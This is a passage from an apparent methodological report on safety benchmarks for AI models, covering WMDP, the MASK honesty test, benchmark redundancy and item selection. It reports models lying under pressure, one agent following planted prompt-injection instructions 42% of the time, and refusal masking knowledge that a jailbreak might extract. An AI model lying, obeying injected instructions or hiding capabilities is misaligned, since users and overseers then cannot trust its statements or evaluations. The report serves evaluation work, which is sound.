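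WMDP adds little to the ranking of ordinary models, since reasoning scores explain about 79% of the variance in its scores. It is more useful for finding exceptions. Suppose a developer removes dangerous material from a model's training data, and the model's reasoning score is one standard deviation above average. The correlation predicts a WMDP safety score 0.89 standard deviations below average, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.79), or 0.46 standard deviations. If the model's safety score is average instead, it is almost two typical errors safer than predicted. The removal may have worked, and a general capability score wouldn't have shown this.

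Refusals, which Desai and colleagues counted as wrong answers, can produce the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused so many questions that it could have scored at most 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Such a score doesn't distinguish a model that never learned the material from one that knows it but refuses to answer, and a jailbreak might extract the knowledge from the second. The developer should report the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions separately, and preferably also test a version of the model without refusal training.

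### MASK and lying

Many truthfulness benchmarks reward knowledge as well as honesty, because they count a false statement as a failure whether the model is lying or mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to separate the two. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made so that someone will accept it as true. A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one.

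Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the model in a situation where the false answer would be convenient, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a client, and record what it states.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, ask two further questions about related details.
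3. Have an AI grader translate every reply into a definite answer, or mark it as evasive or inconsistent.
4. Compare the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

The poverty rate was 11.4%. A model that answers "above 5%" when asked neutrally but "below 5%" under pressure has the facts right and is lying. A model that answers "below 5%" both times is mistaken but honest. A test that scored only the answer given under pressure would not distinguish the two models.

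Among ten well-known models tested on MASK, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. The results were quite different from those of earlier truthfulness tests. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), but honesty tended to fall (−0.60). *Safetywashing* found that scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose with capability (correlation 0.81). MASK used compute rather than a capability score, but the two usually rise together.

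The negative sign is less certain than the difference between the two correlations. With 27 independent models, the interval around −0.60 would be −0.80 to −0.28, and these models come from only five families. The honesty score also favours weak models. It is 1 minus the share of all examples in which the model lies, and a model without a consistent belief can't be counted as lying. Ren and colleagues found that smaller models give consistent answers less often. An invented example shows the effect:

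| | Examples with a consistent belief | Lies when it has one | Lies among all examples | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 50% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Large model | 90% | 50% | 45% | 0.55 |

The two models lie equally often when they have a belief to contradict, but the small one looks more honest. Treating it as more honest is the same kind of error as counting an agent's failure to act as caution. A fairer comparison of honesty with capability would use only examples in which a model has a consistent belief.

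Three checks support the measurement. People labelled 150 examples and agreed with the automated result in 86.4% of them. When GPT-4o was asked afterwards whether its statement had been true, its answer matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the clear cases. The third check used each model's choices between outcomes to estimate how strongly it prefers honest actions, such as admitting a costly mistake, to dishonest ones, such as forging a signature. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less. The correlation was −0.52 across all examples, and stronger after excluding those where the model had no consistent belief.

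MASK probably measures something that accuracy tests miss, because its design separates honesty from accuracy and the two scores follow different patterns. The study tested models from early 2025 or before, so the correlations need to be checked again on current ones. It would also help to know whether the models that lie most on MASK mislead people most often in real use, for instance by claiming to have finished work they haven't done.

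## Deciding whether to add, merge or drop a benchmark

The research group now knows how reliable its benchmark's score is, how closely the score follows capability and the old safety scores, and how much it improves prediction. The developer has to use these results to decide whether to add, merge or drop the benchmark. The table lists the possible results in the order to check them.

| Result for the new benchmark | Decision | Next step |
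|---|---|---|
| Unreliable score | Don't add it yet | Add items or fix the grading, then repeat every comparison |
| Reliable, but explained by capability | Keep it out of safety rankings | Run it only if its absolute level matters, as with dangerous knowledge |
| Reliable, but duplicates a safety score | Merge the two, or keep the better one | Count them once in any average, and run the dropped one occasionally |
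| Distinct, with no known link to an outcome | Put it on trial | Run it without letting it affect decisions, and record an outcome to test it against |
| Distinct, and improves prediction | Add it | Report it separately, and repeat the test on later models |

Many groups won't get a clear answer, because with 20 models the interval around a correlation will often include the redundancy threshold. In that case, the group should also put the benchmark on trial while it tests more models. The trial needs an end date, or the suite will fill up with benchmarks that nobody ever evaluates. The trial also has to include other developers' models, because one company releases too few to settle the question.

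Two benchmarks are worth merging when they measure the same construct imprecisely. If both measure refusal, for example, the developer can pool their items and score them by one rule, which gives a steadier measure of refusal without counting it twice. If the budget allows only one, the developer should keep the benchmark that better separates current models and includes harmless requests. Before dropping the other, the developer should check whether some part of it, such as the requests on one topic, gives different results from the rest and is worth keeping.

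### Dropping benchmarks that others predict

Old benchmarks should face the same test as new ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the typical error was below 15% of the score. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar exercise with 54 benchmark scores, most of them for AI agents, with a typical error of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. That paper treats benchmarks with small prediction errors as redundant and those with large ones as adding unique information.

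Neither figure is enough to justify dropping a safety benchmark. An error of 15% could mean that a model predicted to refuse 95% of harmful requests refuses only 81%, so it fails almost four times as often as predicted. The error can also be small because the models' scores barely differ. Almost every model that Li and colleagues tested on InjecAgent had a perfect score. Guessing a perfect score for every model would give a typical error of zero, so the benchmark would look redundant, even though one model tested on it followed the attacker 42% of the time.

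In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) looks for the few benchmarks that best predict all the others. In MMLU scores for 5,452 models, five of the 57 subjects explained 92% of the variance in the rest. But the method needs a lot of data. In a collection of 83 models and 49 benchmarks with two thirds of the scores missing, one way of choosing five benchmarks had a predicted R² of 0.76, but its actual R² on new models was −0.09, which is worse than guessing the average.

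This kind of selection tends to leave out a benchmark that resembles no other, because its scores don't help predict the rest, even though it may be the safety suite's only test of some harm. Smola suggests starting the selection from a list of mandatory benchmarks and running the full suite from time to time. Smola applies the opposite criterion to the design of a new benchmark, which adds information when the existing ones jointly predict its scores poorly.

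### Objections to requiring added prediction

Sechrest required that a new test improve on the predictions assessors can make from the information they already have. This requirement works well when models differ and someone has recorded an outcome, but there are good arguments against applying it to every safety benchmark.

*Some harms are too rare and severe for statistics alone to justify dropping a benchmark.* Suppose every model in the panel refuses all 200 requests for help with a biological weapon. The score doesn't vary, so it can't improve any regression, and there are no recorded attacks to predict. Dropping the benchmark would still be reckless. Yu and colleagues recommend judging risk as engineers do, by severity as well as likelihood. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6% of one set of copyright requests. They combine this rate with rough estimates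 of how often users try such requests, how often infringement leads to a lawsuit and what damages courts award. The resulting expected cost is around $10,000 a year for a platform with 3.6 million queries a year. For a harm a thousand times as severe, the same rates would imply $10 million a year.

This is a good reason to exempt such tests from the prediction requirement, but the group still needs evidence that they work. It can run the test on a model without refusal training, which should fail many items. It should also state what failure rate a perfect score rules out. If a model passes all n items, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate for similar requests is about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 items. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. A second benchmark for the same harm should have to find failures that the first misses.

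*A saturated benchmark can catch a regression.* Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it used to do and should have a pass rate near 100%. Once agents have mastered a capability test, it can "graduate" into the regression suite. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 158 benchmarks, mostly of capability, and likewise propose using saturated benchmarks as basic sanity checks.

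The developer should therefore keep InjecAgent, with a fixed pass mark, and leave it out of rankings. The developer can probably shorten the benchmark too, but how much depends on the smallest failure rate that would be worrying. If a model follows planted instructions 42% of the time, ten randomly chosen cases have a 99.6% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the failure rate is 1%, the developer needs about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one.

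*The parts of a composite need not correlate.* The Apgar score for newborns was an earlier example, and a developer could likewise define safety as a list of separate harms. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a guide to assessing health questionnaires, calls this a formative model, in which the items together make up the construct. Its example is a stress measure that asks about job loss, bereavement and divorce, which need not occur together. In a reflective model, every item is instead a sign of the same underlying property, so the items should correlate.

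Choosing items because they correlate highly with each other can make a measure worse. *Psychological Assessment of Illness Denial in Medical Settings* cites Wright and Feinstein's warning that scales built from such items may have poor clinical validity.

This is an argument against requiring the parts to agree with each other, which is different from requiring each one to improve prediction. A doctor could still ask whether skin colour, one of the five Apgar signs, improves a forecast based on the other four. The developer should remove any part that neither covers a separate harm nor improves prediction.

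*Training can weaken the correlation between two benchmarks.* HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 in the 134-model study described earlier. If a developer drops SORRY-Bench and then trains its models on requests like HarmBench's, their HarmBench scores may rise without any change in how they would answer SORRY-Bench. Smola similarly warns that pruning a suite could lead developers to overfit to the remaining benchmarks.

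The developer can guard against this by keeping SORRY-Bench in reserve and running it at major releases. If a model is one standard deviation above average on HarmBench but average on SORRY-Bench, its SORRY-Bench score is almost two typical errors below the prediction, by the same calculation as for WMDP. Training may then have improved the HarmBench score more than the model's behaviour, and the developer should use both benchmarks regularly.

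Two benchmarks can rank models identically and still support different release decisions, because the developer has to decide whether a model meets a safety threshold, not whether it is safer than another model. For example, a model might comply with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and 12% of fictional ones. A developer who tested it on 300 direct requests would expect about one failure and might approve the release, but would expect about 36 failures on 300 fictional requests.

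When a benchmark suite is used to approve models, the developer can count how many approvals the new benchmark would change. Suppose 30 of 40 models pass the old suite, and five of those 30 fail the new benchmark under a limit fixed in advance. Human testers then try to get harmful help from all 30 without knowing which ones failed. If they succeed with four of the five that failed and only three of the other 25, the new benchmark has improved the decision. This still tests whether the new benchmark improves prediction, but the outcome is yes or no instead of a ranking.

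A threshold also needs a margin for error. With 300 items and a true refusal rate of 95%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a score of 96% doesn't show that a model meets a 95% requirement.

### Removing questions instead of whole benchmarks

The cost of a suite depends mostly on how many questions it contains, so a developer can often save more by shortening benchmarks than by dropping one. Item response theory gives a rule for choosing which questions to keep. The information that an item provides about a model is

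a² × P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing it. With a discrimination of 1, an item that the model passes half the time provides 0.25, while one that it passes 98% of the time provides about 0.02. For placing this model on the scale, the first item is worth about 13 of the second.

A static short test gives every model the same informative items. An adaptive test re-estimates the model's level after each answer and picks the item most informative at that level. Adaptive tests usually need fewer items, but different models answer different ones.

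Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in eight safety benchmarks and built a static 25-item test for each. The 75 items make up under 2% of the suite. The researchers chose the items using three quarters of the models and checked the results on the rest, across 20 random splits.

| Test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
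|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items carefully greatly improved the truthfulness ranking but made very little difference for contextual harm. Even 25 random items ranked models well on the other two factors, which shows how much the questions overlap. Careful selection also helps less as tests get longer. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. An error of about 0.05 is acceptable for tracking a model during training but too large for checking whether it meets a 95% limit.

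In June 2026, Spagliardi and colleagues published a similar study of six safety benchmarks, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Adaptive testing reduced the number of questions by at least 80% on every benchmark where it reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full results. On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 adversarial prompts, six questions were enough. Static tests cut the number of questions by 80% to 99.8%.

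There were two exceptions. On HarmBench, random questions did as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, about 556 random questions reached 0.90, while adaptive testing reached only 0.82 after 3,000. The 0.90 target is also fairly loose. The researchers measured it on ten models at a time, which allows four models to be two places out of position. That could easily change which of two leading models looks safer.

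Ai2 found that 10% of the questions in its 16 benchmarks gave nearly the same results on models' safety and reasoning as the full set, and 50% often came even closer. It selected the questions from the same benchmarks it had used to fit its statistical model, so the match may be less close on new benchmarks.

### What a short test can miss

A short test that reproduces old rankings may not catch a new failure, because the selection rule favours items on which current models differ and removes those that every model passes. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items with almost no variation before building their static tests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items with no variation.

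Suppose 20 of the fourth benchmark's 300 requests ask for a forged prescription, and every current model refuses all of them. A 25-item short test would then contain none of the 20. If the next model complies with all 20, its full score drops by 6.7 points, but its score on the short test doesn't change. This would happen even if the short test had reproduced past rankings perfectly.

Testing on held-out models doesn't remove this problem when a random split puts models of the same generation in both sets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their items may not stay informative for future models, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination apply only to the models they tested. In Smola's study of whole benchmarks, a selection made without one group of benchmarks predicted that group no better than a random selection.

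Short tests are still useful for frequent checks during training, as long as the developer runs the full benchmark before release. Between full runs, the developer can add a fresh random sample of the omitted questions each time. In the example, a sample of 50 of the 275 omitted requests would have about a 98% chance of including at least one on prescriptions. Changing the sample also makes it harder to train a model on the test. Ai2 warns that someone could also use the item estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass.

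### Weighting benchmarks in an average

An average over redundant benchmarks counts one behaviour several times. For example, if a suite has one privacy benchmark, one truthfulness benchmark and several nearly identical refusal benchmarks, refusal has more weight in the average than privacy or truthfulness.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each refusal benchmark | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Privacy | 0.60 | 0.80 |
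| Truthfulness | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average with one refusal benchmark | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average with four refusal benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Adding three near-copies of the refusal benchmark puts model P ahead of model Q, although neither model has changed. The developer can avoid this by averaging the refusal benchmarks before combining that average with the privacy and truthfulness scores.

Pooling all the questions creates a different problem, because longer benchmarks count for more. In the suite that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench-Hard would get 26% of the weight and the health benchmark 4%, because one has 1,318 items and the other 200. A benchmark's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If scores range from 0.97 to 1.00 on one benchmark and from 0.40 to 0.90 on another, the first has almost no effect on the ranking even when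 both have equal weight.

The weights should reflect how much harm each failure could do, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels. For a release decision, setting a separate minimum score for each construct is safer than using any average, because a high refusal score then can't offset a privacy failure.

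### A reporting list for benchmark authors

Li and colleagues propose eight things that every agent-safety benchmark should report, including its over-refusal rate, the variation between runs, a check of any AI grader and the correlation with capability. They also suggest that researchers agree on a common set of eight to ten benchmarks covering all the main risks. New benchmarks could then be compared with that set. Their list omits correlations with other safety benchmarks and evidence that the score predicts an outcome, and a developer needs both to decide what to add.

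The list below includes them. In the invented example, the fourth refusal benchmark is distinct from the benchmark most similar to it, but the interval for how much it improves prediction includes zero, so the developer would use it on a trial basis.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property, and the score that stands for it | Declining harmful requests framed as fiction; share of 300 requests refused |
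| Rivals | The existing benchmarks most likely to duplicate it | A role-play jailbreak test and three tests of direct requests |
| Panel | Numbers of models and developers, and release dates | 50 models from 20 developers, January 2025 to October 2026 |
| Reliability | Results from split halves, repeated runs and a second grader | 0.90, 0.94 and 0.92 |
| Capability correlation | The capability tests used, and the correlation with its interval | MMLU-Pro and GPQA; 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.50) |
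| Agreement with rivals | The correlation with each rival, and the redundancy threshold after allowing for noise | Role-play test 0.50 (0.22 to 0.68), threshold 0.70; direct requests 0.41 to 0.48 |
| Added prediction | The outcome, the scores already in the regression, and the gain on held-out models with its interval | Testers' failure rate, beyond capability and the four rivals; 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.12) |
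| Not tested | Risks, settings and kinds of model left out | Long conversations, languages other than English, agents with tools |
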